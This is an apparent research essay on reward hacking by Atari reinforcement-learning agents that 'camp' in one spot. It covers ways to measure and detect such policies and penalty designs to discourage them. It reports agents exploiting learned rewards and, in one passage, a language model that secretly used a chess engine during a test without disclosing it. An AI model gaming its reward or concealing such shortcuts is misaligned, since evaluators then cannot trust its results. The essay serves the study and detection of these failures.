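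The Atari examples come from Ibarz and colleagues, whose agents trained on learned rewards instead of the game score. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips and chose the better one in each pair. A network then learned to assign a reward to each moment so that the preferred clips had higher totals. Its input included the last few frames but not the agent's action, so an agent that found a screen with a high reward could keep collecting that reward by staying there.

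The team then stopped updating some of these networks and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, the new agents did much worse than agents trained while the network was still learning. Their reward from the network rose while their game scores fell sharply.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, a detective game, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, when it should have jumped up to catch the suspect. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate flaw, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

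Both agents fit the inequality, but it is less clear why the networks rewarded these positions. Marklund and colleagues explain it by saying that people prefer clips that seem to be leading somewhere good. However, most of the labels in these experiments came from a program that compared clips by their true score, and these networks seem to come from those runs. Ibarz and colleagues point to timing instead. Their networks matched the true reward less closely over short intervals, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment.

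Human annotators did cause similar problems in other runs. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which created "reward pits" that trapped it in repetitive behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

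### Comparing the camper with a play-through

You can find out which cause is at work by comparing the camper's return with the return of a person or script playing the game as intended. Both returns need to be calculated from the same starting point, under the exact training reward.

The exact training reward includes the clipping and any penalties. The discount factor, frame skip and rule for ending an episode must also match those in training. It is best to record the rewards while the person or script is playing, because with sticky actions, replaying the same button presses later will produce a different game. For the same reason, the comparison should use averages over several episodes of each.

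If the play-through has the higher return, camping is not the best policy under the training reward. The agent either never found a better policy or found one and failed to keep it, as happened in some of the Zaxxon runs. If the camper has the higher return, camping is better than that particular play-through under the same reward, but a more skilful player might still beat it. This second result is therefore weaker, and it proves very little if the play-through came from a clumsy script.

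When the calculation favours the camper, the next step is to repeat it with one setting changed at a time, which requires no new training. In the invented game, raising the discount factor to 0.999 leaves the camper ahead, 50 to 4.5. Removing the clipping instead puts the play-through ahead, 774 to 500, so clipping is the setting to change first.

Published scores allow a rough version of the comparison. Pohlen and colleagues list Rainbow's average score next to the best episode by an expert human:

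| Game | Rainbow | Expert human |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,358 | 7,465 |
| Kangaroo | 14,638 | 36,300 |
| Krull | 8,742 | 13,730 |
| Gopher | 70,355 | 22,520 |

Toromanoff and colleagues saw Rainbow-type agents fall into loops in the first three games. The expert earned more points in those games, so higher-scoring policies exist. But the agents trained on clipped, discounted rewards, and under those rewards an expert who earns a few large rewards could have a lower return than an agent that collects many small ones.

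Kangaroo would be a good game for the full test because researchers disagree about why agents don't climb. Toromanoff and colleagues blame a lack of exploration, and add that clipping may make the problem worse by hiding any larger reward for reaching the next level. Delfosse and colleagues say agents stay on the bottom floor because they get more reward there. Calculating the clipped, discounted return of the expert's game would show whether Toromanoff and colleagues' agents had anything to gain by climbing.

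## Judging whether a policy is camping and whether that is a failure

Most reports of camping are based on someone watching a video. Logging a few numbers while the agent plays would make the judgement easier to check, though each number misses some kinds of camper.

### What to measure

The share of actions that fire is the easiest measure to compute. It should count all nine actions that press the button. An agent choosing at random among the 18 actions fires half the time, so a share of 50 per cent is unremarkable. A high share is weak evidence of camping in Space Invaders, where a good player also has good reason to keep shooting. In some games, such as Beam Rider, pressing the button does not always fire a shot, so the share can overstate how much the agent shoots.

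Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the actions. If p(a) is the share of an episode's decisions that went to action a, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. Suppose an agent fires on 90 per cent of its decisions, moves left on 5 per cent and moves right on 5 per cent. The three terms are 0.137, 0.216 and 0.216, so its entropy is about 0.57 bits.

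Checking for low action entropy would have missed the Seaquest agents that held down fire and alternated between two diagonals. Two actions used equally often give an entropy of 1 bit, while an agent that makes progress through a level by running right 80 per cent of the time and jumping the rest has only 0.72 bits.

But this formula ignores the order of actions. Computing the entropy of each action given the previous one reveals strict alternation, because down-right always follows down-left.

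| Actions in an episode | Entropy (bits) | Entropy given the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only | 0 | 0 |
| Two firing diagonals in turn | 1 | 0 |
| 80% right, 20% jump, in random order | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| All 18 actions at random | 4.17 | 4.17 |

A longer routine, such as the timed jumps and ducks in Elevator Action, needs a longer history. Researchers also use "entropy" for a different quantity, how random a policy is in a single situation. A skilled agent can be certain of every decision and still use all 18 actions during an episode.

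The spread of an agent's positions is the measure closest to the definition of camping. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work that found where many games store object positions in the console's memory, so a program can log the player's coordinates on every step. One could then report the share of steps spent in the most visited tenth of the screen. That share would be high for the Seaquest agents but not for the car in Bank Heist, which drives around between bonuses. In Kangaroo, an agent might walk the whole width of the bottom floor, so its height matters more than its sideways movement. In Riverraid, the plane can stay at one point on the screen while flying a long way up the river, because the screen scrolls with it.

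Dividing the score by the number of shots gives a rough idea of aim. An agent that sprays shots will score few points per shot. But a camper in a spot where enemies keep arriving may hit nearly everything, and an agent that gets its points from something other than shooting will also have a high score per shot, even if its aim is poor.

Counting the levels an agent finishes comes closer to measuring what most game designers wanted. A count of zero could mean that the agent is camping or that it is too weak to get anywhere, so the count has to be read together with the score. A high count doesn't rule out camping either, because an agent might clear wave after wave of Space Invaders from one place.

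The most informative record is probably a breakdown of the score by source. Different events often give different numbers of points, so a log of the unclipped rewards can show where the points came from. If two events are worth the same, the log also needs to include the objects on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues found that in Kangaroo, fighting monkeys earned 4.5 times as much as reaching the young kangaroo, which is the goal in the game's manual.

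None of these numbers has a cutoff above which an agent counts as a camper. Comparing the agent with a person or script playing the game as intended gives a better standard, if the same program logs both.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, turned this kind of comparison into an automatic test. It needs a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The unknown policy plays, and at regular intervals the detector compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the situation the unknown policy has reached. One of its measures is the Hellinger distance,

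½ · Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))²

where p and q are the two policies' action probabilities. It is 0 when they agree completely and 1 when they have no action in common. If a camper always fires where the trusted policy would fire half the time and move left half the time, the distance is ½ · [(1 − 0.707)² + (0 − 0.707)²], or about 0.29. The detector then takes the average distance over the run, or the range from smallest to largest, as its measure of suspicion.

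Pan and colleagues tried this on 74 policies that controlled simulated traffic or set distancing rules in a simulated COVID epidemic. One of them labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and the team left out the ambiguous ones. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in the table also measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

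| What was wrong with the training reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic: wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic: measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic: speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck: wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
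| COVID: political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. The samples are also small. The top row has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs, so 81.0 per cent means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly.

The two averages did badly on COVID, where the range did best. This may be because larger models tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, and averaging over 200 steps would dilute that difference. An average might work better for detecting camping, because a camper does much the same thing for most of an episode.

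Nobody has shown that comparing a policy with a trusted one would detect camping. Pan and colleagues also trained agents on Riverraid, but they tested their detectors only on traffic and COVID. Camping is hard to detect this way because the detector compares the two policies in the situations the camper has reached. If the trusted policy has never been in that corner of the screen, its preferences there mean little. If any sensible player would shoot from that corner, the two policies agree and the measured distance between them stays small. They disagree mainly about whether to go there and when to leave.

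### Detectors tested on Atari games

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trained agents with five algorithms in 15 environments and ran six detectors on the recorded episodes. The environments were simulated robots, grid worlds, three tasks of their own and five Atari games, including the shooting games Space Invaders and Asteroids.

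Three experts labelled 2,156 of those episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3 per cent of them, and in 28.7 per cent of the Atari episodes. Judged by these labels, 78.4 per cent of the episodes that the combined detectors flagged contained hacking (precision), and the detectors flagged 81.7 per cent of the episodes that contained hacking (recall).

The detectors caught about 375 of the 459 hacking episodes and raised about 103 false alarms. Their precision depends on how common hacking is. If an agent hacked in only 5 per cent of its episodes and the detectors made errors at the same rates, about 41 per cent of their alarms would be right.

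The detector most relevant to camping flags episodes in which the ratio between the training reward and the true objective is unusual. It should catch an agent that scores highly without making progress, if someone has supplied a measure of progress. For Atari, Shihab and colleagues used measures of game completion, but it is unclear what completion would mean in Asteroids, which has no last level.

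Another of the six looks for odd sequences of actions, and it might well pass a camper. It learns from normal episodes how likely each action is after the previous two, and then computes the perplexity of a new episode:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ P(action | previous two actions))

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely actions the model is choosing between at each step. The detector flags an episode if its perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the normal mean, but never because its perplexity is too low.

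For an agent that only fires, the perplexity is 1 divided by the probability that a normal player who has fired twice will fire again. If that probability is 0.8, the camper's perplexity is 1.25, which is close to the minimum of 1, so the detector would treat the episode as very normal play. If normal players fire single, spaced shots and the probability is 0.02, the perplexity is 50 and the detector would probably raise an alarm. The higher probability seems more likely in a shooting game, because at 15 decisions a second, anyone who holds the button down for half a second produces a run of identical actions. Flagging unusually low perplexity as well would catch these campers.

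The headline figures warrant caution. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten runs of each would make 750 runs, so the 15,247 episodes the team analysed would average about 20 per run. Yet they report that hacking usually emerges between episodes 200 and 800, which is possible only if they kept a small sample from each run. They also say they trained one comparison method on the 2,156 "non-hacking" episodes, although by their own count a fifth of those contained hacking.

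The remaining 13,091 episodes had no expert labels. The team counted one of these as hacking when at least three of the detectors flagged it, and rightly did not use these episodes to measure accuracy.

In January 2026 they revised the paper and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The new title emphasises a different method and extends the subject to language models. The six detectors and their results come from the July 2025 version, so anyone quoting the detectors' 78.4 and 81.7 per cent figures should cite that version.

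### Changing the game

A researcher can change the game and see what happens to the score, instead of studying how an agent plays. *HackAtari* does this by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, one group of memory cells holds the cars' colours and another controls their movement, so a program can paint all the cars black or make them stop. *HackAtari* includes 50 such variations on 16 games.

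Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original games for 10 million frames and tested them on altered versions without further training. They also trained agents directly on the altered versions and asked at least three people to play both versions.

| Game and change | Agent, original | Same agent, altered | Agent trained on altered | Human, original | Human, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
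| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |

The Kangaroo result is the most useful one for judging camping. When the researchers removed the monkeys, nothing blocked the agent's way to the young kangaroo, but it scored zero. Its whole score had depended on punching monkeys, and it had not learned to climb.

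An agent trained from the start in the peaceful version also scored 0. That version had no monkeys to punch, so rewards for punching can't explain why the agent didn't climb. Agents learned to reach the young kangaroo when they sometimes started on a higher floor. This supports Toromanoff and colleagues' view that poor exploration is to blame, at least for agents trained this briefly.

It also casts some doubt on the figure of 4.5. People playing the peaceful version averaged 12,200 points, more than six times what the agent earned in the original game. The ratio probably reflects how well those agents could perform each task, and a player who climbs well might earn more by climbing. Monkeys would slow that player down in the original game, so the human score isn't conclusive.

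In Pong, the change showed that the agent was relying on the opponent's paddle to choose where to go. Maps of the agent's attention had not revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that plays properly. The maps that Greydanus and colleagues made for Space Invaders could mislead in the same way. They are good evidence of aiming, but repositioning the aliens would be a stronger test.

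*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test with several algorithms and network designs, focusing on changes that make a game easier. The agents' scores fell heavily while people coped well, and the team concluded that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Easier versions are a fairer test than harder ones, because a lower score on a harder version may only mean that the agent adapts poorly.

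Even so, a drop on an easier version doesn't show that the agent was camping. In Freeway, the agent lost about a fifth of its score when only the cars were repainted. A network may fail to recognise a screen it has never seen. A sensible control is to measure the drop when the game is repainted but plays the same, and to treat only a larger drop on the easier version as possible evidence of camping.

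A steady score when the colours change doesn't rule out camping either. The early Centipede program that sat in the corner and fired used no input from the screen, so it would choose the same actions in any colours and rank among the most robust players on this test.

The change to the game has to target whatever the suspected camper depends on, for example by blocking the safe corner, starting the player somewhere else or stopping the enemies from reappearing. In Seaquest, *HackAtari* can keep the oxygen at 100 per cent. Agents in the original game usually shot enemies until they ran out of air. Agents trained with unlimited oxygen shot more enemies and also learned to surface once they had collected enough divers. So the same kind of agent could learn to surface when it had more time to discover the value of doing so.

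### Whether a high-scoring camper has failed

If the measurements agree that an agent is camping and its score is excellent, many researchers would see nothing wrong. The Arcade Learning Environment reports a score, papers rank agents by it, and nobody tells the agent how the game is meant to be played. On this view, the task is to score points, and an agent that scores more than a person has succeeded.

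People also play this way. One of the researchers behind the Kung-Fu Master program copied its crouching punches, and standing still to shoot is common enough in shooting games that players call it "camping". It would be odd to accept a tactic from a person who wants a high score and fault an agent for using it.

The opposing view is that points were only a way to get the agent to play the game. Kangaroo's manual describes a rescue, and an agent that spends the whole game punching monkeys on the ground floor has not attempted one. The agent scores 0 in the peaceful version, so a researcher who reads its score in the ordinary game as evidence of planning or navigation will be wrong about what it can do.

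The manual is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Kangaroo's designers wanted players to rescue the young kangaroo, but they also chose to award points for punching monkeys. In Space Invaders, the player's only task is to shoot, and it is hard to see why a manual would rule out doing that from one spot. The designers were also making games to entertain people in the early 1980s and had no goals for a neural network. Whether camping is a failure depends on what the person training the agent wants, and that person may have chosen the game for quite different reasons.

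I think this explains most of the disagreement.

A camping policy is a failure if the goal is an agent that finishes levels, but it can count as a success when comparing how well learning algorithms maximise score.

The two sides disagree only about agents that camp and score highly. Agents train on clipped and discounted rewards, so camping can be a failure even when judged by score. The looping Bank Heist agent finished with a poor score, and the Bowling agent that avoided strikes gave up points, so both sides would count these as failures.

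A formal definition helps to show what they disagree about. According to Shihab and colleagues, the first one came from Skalse and colleagues, who compare a training reward with a true reward. The training reward is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A single pair of policies is enough to break this condition:

training return of B > training return of A, while true return of B < true return of A

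If the true reward is the number of levels finished, the training reward in the previous section's invented shooting game is hackable, even though camping is not the best policy under it. With unclipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, the play-through has a training return of 774 and the camper has 500. A slower player who needs 400 steps to finish a level, for the same 5,000 points, has a return of only about 91. Switching from slow play to camping therefore raises the training return but cuts the levels finished to zero. This matters in practice because an agent that is still learning plays more like the slow player than an expert.

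Whether camping counts as reward hacking depends on the true reward, which the definition can't determine. The camper is hacking if the true reward is the number of levels finished, but no policy can be hacking if the true reward is the same as the training reward.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, found a similar ambiguity in a chess test of OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. The instructions described the test as measuring "your ability" to play chess, and the model could access a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Just replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten.

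Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish between interpreting an unclear task plausibly and breaking a stated rule. Brendan Long replied that an AI system that needs exact wording is dangerous anyway, because people using it in practice can't try every phrasing to find one that works. Both points seem right, since Hoang is discussing whether to accuse the model of cheating and Long is discussing whether people can safely rely on it.

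An Atari agent is a simpler case because it reads no instructions and learns only from the training reward, so it has no stated rule to break. Whether its camping is a failure depends on how well that reward served the person who chose it, and judging that requires a record of what the person wanted.

The practical way to decide whether camping is a failure is to write down the intended objective, with a measurement and a threshold, before training starts. For Kangaroo, the objective might be "reaches the young kangaroo in at least half of 100 episodes", which a camping policy fails. For an algorithm comparison, it might be "averages more than 2,000 points, by any method the game allows", which a camping policy may meet.

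The timing matters because people who already know the score can easily fit the objective to it, calling the same camping in a corner a clever strategy if the agent scored well and a hack if it scored badly. People may also disagree about the objective. Shihab and colleagues had five experts separately propose definitions of the true objectives for their environments, then rate them over three rounds until at least 80 per cent rated a definition 4 or higher out of 5. They still list contested objectives among the limits of their method.

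One person training one agent doesn't need a panel, but their written objective can still be incomplete. Someone who asks a Gopher agent to "keep at least one carrot for ten minutes" may get one that defends its last carrot with inhuman reflexes, then realise they wanted all three saved. That agent still met its objective, and the revised objective applies to the next agent.

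## Designing a penalty on actions

The most direct response to a camping policy that fails the designer's objective is an action penalty, which subtracts a small amount from the training reward whenever the agent fires, repeats itself or stays in one place. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of such a penalty on an Atari game, so the evidence comes from other shooting games, Pokémon Red and text-based tasks. Simple arithmetic can still rule out many penalties before training starts.

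### A charge per shot

The simplest design charges a fixed amount c for every shot:

new reward = clipped reward − c·f

Here f is 1 if the chosen action presses the fire button and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty has to apply to all nine actions that press the button.

The invented shooting game used earlier shows how large c would have to be. With clipped rewards, the camper fires on every step and earns 0.05 per step, while the play-through earns 1 for each level of 200 steps. Suppose that getting through a level takes n shots, none of which scores. Leaving discounting aside for the moment, the camper now earns 0.05 − c per step and the play-through earns (1 − n·c)/200. The play-through is ahead when

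c > 0.045 / (1 − n/200)

An agent that does nothing earns 0, so the penalty must also leave the play-through with a positive total reward, which means c < 1/n. If a level takes 10 shots, any penalty between about 0.047 and 0.1 satisfies both conditions. At 20 shots, both limits are 0.05 and the range disappears. For levels that take 20 shots or more, a penalty large enough to put the play-through ahead of camping also makes it worse than doing nothing.

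The same reasoning works for any game in which the camper earns more reward and fires more often. If the camper earns r₁ per step with s₁ shots per step, and intended play earns r₂ with s₂ shots, the charge has to satisfy

(r₁ − r₂) / (s₁ − s₂) < c < r₂ / s₂

A penalty of c per shot can work only if intended play earns more reward per shot than camping does, that is, if r₂/s₂ > r₁/s₁. The logs described in the previous section are enough to check this, as long as the rewards are the clipped ones. In Space Invaders, every point comes from a shot, so intended play can meet this condition only if the agent shoots more accurately than it does when camping.

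Discounting narrows the range of workable penalties, because the agent receives the penalty for each shot immediately but the reward only at the end of the level. The table gives the workable penalties in the invented game if the shots are spread evenly over the level.

| Shots per level | No discounting | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.046 to 0.200 | 0.047 to 0.181 | 0.050 to 0.062 |
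| 10 | 0.047 to 0.100 | 0.048 to 0.090 | none |
| 15 | 0.049 to 0.067 | 0.049 to 0.060 | none |
| 20 | none | none | none |

With the common discount factor of 0.99, no penalty works if a level takes more than six shots. All of these ranges also assume that the stationary agent keeps firing on every step instead of learning to aim.

### Charging for shots in Doom and Space Fortress

In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) trained agents for deathmatches in Doom, a first-person shooter in which the player hunts opponents through a maze. Their first agents fired constantly, which could hit an enemy who walked into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition didn't stop this, and a large one stopped the agents from firing at all.

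Lample and Chaplot suspected that the agents couldn't recognise enemies reliably. If so, that would explain the result. When an agent can't tell whether an enemy is in front of it, every shot is worth about the same on average, so it does best to always shoot if the penalty is below that value and never shoot if the penalty is above it.

They then trained the network to detect whether an enemy was on the screen as well as to play. It reached 90 per cent accuracy within a few hours, and the agents played much better in every scenario tried. The final agent still received a penalty for shooting, but it now had a way to tell good shots from bad ones.

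In Space Fortress, the size of the penalty determined whether the agent learned anything. Psychologists designed this arcade game in the 1980s to study how people learn skills. The player flies a ship around a fortress and has to hit it ten times, leaving at least a quarter of a second between shots, then destroy it with a rapid double shot. The game deducts 2 points for every missile and 100 for losing the ship, and awards 100 for destroying the fortress.

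*Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (Agarwal, Hope and Sycara, 2018) clipped these rewards, which made the penalty for firing a missile the same as the penalty for losing a ship, −1. It therefore set the missile penalty separately at −0.05. In the easier version of the game, where the ship turns to face the fortress automatically, the best agent averaged 2,732 points. With the missile penalty back at −1 and nothing else changed, the agent averaged −5,470 points and never destroyed the fortress.

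They attribute the failure to the agent no longer being able to tell a shot from a death. The small reward per shot may also have contributed. During training, the agent received 1 point for each of the ten slow hits and 3 for destroying the fortress, so a perfect attack earned about 13 points for 12 shots. With a penalty of 1 per shot, a perfect attack nets about 1 point, and an attack with two misses loses points. With a penalty of 0.05 per shot, a perfect attack nets more than 12 points.

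### A repeat penalty

A charge per shot costs the same whether the agent fires once or for a minute without pause. A repeat penalty lets the agent use any action freely for a while and then charges more as the streak grows. If k is the number of times in a row that the agent has chosen the same action, and k₀ is the number allowed free, a simple version is

new reward = clipped reward − c·max(0, k − k₀)

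The penalty can grow faster than this. *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (2025) gives a formula for agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard:

penalty = 3·(2^(k − 2) − 1), for k greater than 2

The penalty is 3 for the third repetition, 9 for the fourth, 21 for the fifth and 765 for the tenth. In an Atari game with rewards clipped to 1, ten identical actions in a row would incur a penalty larger than the total reward most episodes could produce.

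Limits on how many times in a row an agent repeats an action also need converting into seconds. Three repetitions are a lot for an agent that types commands, but an Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second gets through three in a fifth of a second. Moving the ship across the screen in Space Invaders means repeating the same action for much longer than that.

Repeating the same action is often good play. In *Learning to Repeat*, Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2017) let an Atari agent choose both an action and how long to repeat it, from 1 to 30 steps. This agent beat the ordinary agent in 26 of 33 games.

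| Game | Ordinary agent | Agent that chooses how long to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 2,800 | 18,077 |
| Space Invaders | 1,269 | 2,252 |
| Bank Heist | 1,731 | 3,365 |
| Demon Attack | 26,743 | 7,499 |
| Name This Game | 12,101 | 1,753 |

Some of the gain may come from extra practice, because both agents made 100 million decisions and longer decisions cover more of the game. Still, a penalty that starts after three repetitions would have penalised the second agent for much of what it did well in Seaquest.

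### Repeating what has just failed

One way around this is to penalise repetition only when the first attempt failed. Yin and May (2019), in *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing*, did this in Zork, a text adventure played by typing commands. Their agents kept typing "go west" even though the game replied each time that they needed a machete. When an agent repeated a command that had just earned a negative reward, Yin and May subtracted a further 0.1, and the penalty accumulated if the agent immediately tried again.

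Repeated failed attempts fell from 8.73 per cent of training steps (181,209 of 2,075,356) to 3.51 per cent (56,058 of 1,596,224). The agent also learned much faster and reached its final level of play after about half a million steps.

The penalty may not account for all of the drop. These agents at first chose every command at random, and the random share fell steadily to almost nothing over two million steps. If both runs followed this schedule, about 60 per cent of commands were random in the shorter run, which had the penalty, and about 48 per cent in the longer one. An agent picking at random from 130 commands seldom repeats one immediately, so the shorter run would have had fewer repetitions even without the penalty.

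Yin and May's penalty depends on the situation as well as the action, and newer work on language-model agents also considers both. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) points out that a repeated action can be useful once the situation has changed, so it counts how often the agent has repeated an action in the same state. It describes the state by features such as location and inventory, and leaves out the step number, which changes even when the agent is stuck.

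*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, counting a step as a loop if the agent repeats an earlier request to a software tool and gets exactly the same answer. Penalising each such step during training cut the share of tasks containing a loop from 57.3 to 15.0 per cent. A different method, which trained the model to prefer the action that later got it out of the loop, cut the share to 6.1 per cent. But this second method barely improved the success rate of the smaller model tested, which rose from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent of tasks.

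*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent sees something it has already seen in that episode. In an Atari game, two screens would hardly ever match exactly, because the enemies move and the score changes with every hit. An agent that sits in the corner in Centipede and shoots would therefore rarely be penalised. The comparison has to use a much coarser description, such as the player's position to the nearest few pixels together with the chosen action.

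### A position penalty

A camper can also pay for where it is. The simplest rule charges an amount d on every step in which the player moves less than some distance θ:

new reward = clipped reward − d, if the distance moved is less than θ

In the invented game, the camper pays d on every step. If the play-through never stands still, any d above 0.045 puts it ahead, with no upper limit. If the play-through stands still for a share q of its steps, perhaps waiting for a gap between enemies, the workable range is

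0.045 / (1 − q) < d < 0.005 / q

An agent that does nothing is now penalised too, so wandering about without scoring becomes the alternative that sets the upper limit on the penalty. The range of workable penalties disappears once standing still takes up 10 per cent of the play-through.

Wu and Tian (2017), in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, penalised a Doom agent for both shooting and staying in place, and published the penalty values. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Gunner*, give a more recent set of values for the same game, based largely on Lample and Chaplot's design.

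| Event | Wu and Tian | Sun and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Killing an enemy | +1 | +10 |
| Dying | −1 | −10 |
| Using one unit of ammunition, or shooting | −0.04 | −0.2 |
| Shots that cancel out one kill | 25 | 50 |
| Staying put, per action | −0.03 | none |
| Moving, per unit of distance | +0.00009 | +0.00009 |
| Being alive, per action | −0.008 | none |

In Wu and Tian's version, the penalty for standing still for about 33 actions, or three or four seconds of play, cancels the reward for one kill. An ambush therefore increases the agent's total reward only if enemies come past fairly often.

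Even so, one of their bots camped. It didn't move much on the simple square map where it was trained, and on the more complicated competition map it stayed in one place and ambushed opponents. Bots that had also trained on the competition map kept moving, and one of them won the competition with 559 points against 413 for the runner-up. For training on that map, Wu and Tian had raised θ from 8 units to 15 to keep the agent moving. The map and the number of opponents changed at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the stricter penalty.

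One of the simpler agents in Sun and Zhang's comparison, a DQN, also stayed in a small part of the map. It made 114 kills, against 345 for their best agent. They attribute this to poor exploration and a lack of memory. The DQN probably trained with the same rewards as the other agents. If so, the penalty for shooting and the bonus for moving weren't enough to make it leave that area.

A rule based on the last step alone can't catch an agent that shuffles left and right. Counting visits can. The program divides the map into cells, keeps a count N of recent visits to each one, and charges more as the count rises, for example

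new reward = clipped reward − d·√N

*The Irrational Machine* (2025), which studies agents that navigate a grid, also makes the penalty grow more slowly than the number of visits, to avoid strange behaviour. If the penalty grows with the square root of the number of visits, the hundredth visit to a cell is penalised 10 times as much as the first. In a scrolling game such as Riverraid, the cells have to be positions along the river rather than on the screen, or the agent will be penalised even when its plane is making good progress.

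### Detecting repeated patterns

The agents that Defazio and Graepel watched in Seaquest alternated between two diagonal moves, so they never built up a streak of identical actions. To catch them, a program can compare each action with the one p steps earlier. Over a window of the last W actions, the matching share is

M(p) = (number of steps on which the action equals the one p steps earlier) / W

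The Seaquest agents would have M(1) = 0 and M(2) = 1. An agent choosing at random among 18 actions has a matching share M(p) of about 0.06 for every p. The penalty applies whenever M(p) exceeds a cutoff, such as 0.9, for any p up to some maximum. The window has to be several times longer than the longest pattern it should detect, so a long routine may need a window of several hundred decisions.

Walking steadily in one direction also gives M(1) = 1, so a matching share alone would penalise progress. *The Irrational Machine* deals with this by requiring three things at once before it declares a loop:

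- The agent's recent positions repeat in a cycle of at most three.
- The agent has hardly got any closer to its goal over the window.
- A large share of its steps return to cells it has just visited.

The second condition needs a measure of distance to the goal. That is easy to define in Kangaroo and much harder in Asteroids.

### Bonuses for movement and variety

A designer can reward an agent for moving instead of penalising it for staying still. In a game of fixed length, policies rank the same under either scheme, because a reward of 0.05 for each step with movement gives every policy exactly 0.05 per step more than a penalty of 0.05 for each step without it.

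If the agent can affect how long the episode lasts, penalties give it a reason to end the episode early, while bonuses give it a reason to prolong it. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) describes the basic shooting exercise for Doom, which deliberately uses a penalty this way. The agent loses 1 point for every action and earns 100 for killing the monster, which ends the episode, so it learns to shoot quickly. A uniform penalty like this can't discourage camping in itself, because moving is penalised as much as shooting.

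Lample and Chaplot found a small bonus for distance travelled very helpful. The agent explored the map sooner and stopped turning in circles. The danger is that an agent can collect a distance bonus by walking back and forth. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves a theorem about which bonuses avoid this. Let x and y be the agent's progress before and after a step, as numbers from 0 to 1, and let F(x, y) be the bonus for that step. Every round trip earns exactly 0 if and only if the bonus has the form

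F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x)

for some function h. One direction is easy, because the differences cancel when the agent returns to where it started. For the other, define h(x) as F(0, x). Going from 0 to 0 must earn nothing, and going from 0 to x and back must earn nothing, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The trip from 0 to x to y and back to 0 must also earn nothing, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, which is the formula.

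A bonus for distance walked fails this test because an agent that walks ten units and back is rewarded for twenty. A bonus for height gained in Kangaroo passes if the agent loses the same amount of reward on the way down.

A variety bonus rewards the agent for using several different actions within a short window. It needs no information about the game, but an agent can earn it by pressing buttons that do nothing useful. The bonus therefore has to be much smaller than the reward for scoring.

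### PokeRL

The fullest published example of these designs working together is a system for Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) trained PPO agents on the game's first three tasks: leaving the house, reaching the tall grass and winning the first battle. Without penalties, the agents kept pressing the A button, did nothing, or paced between two tiles.

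The system counts how many times in a row the agent presses A, presses B or stays in the same place. It subtracts 0.1 from the reward after three repetitions and a further 0.2 beyond five. A separate penalty applies when the agent has visited a tile more than three times in an episode, and it grows after five visits. Two other detectors look for repeated patterns in the last 20 actions and for frequent returns to the same small area. The agent gets a small bonus for breaking a pattern, and another when its last few actions include at least four different ones.

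| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Movement, share of actions | 27.2% | 68.2% |
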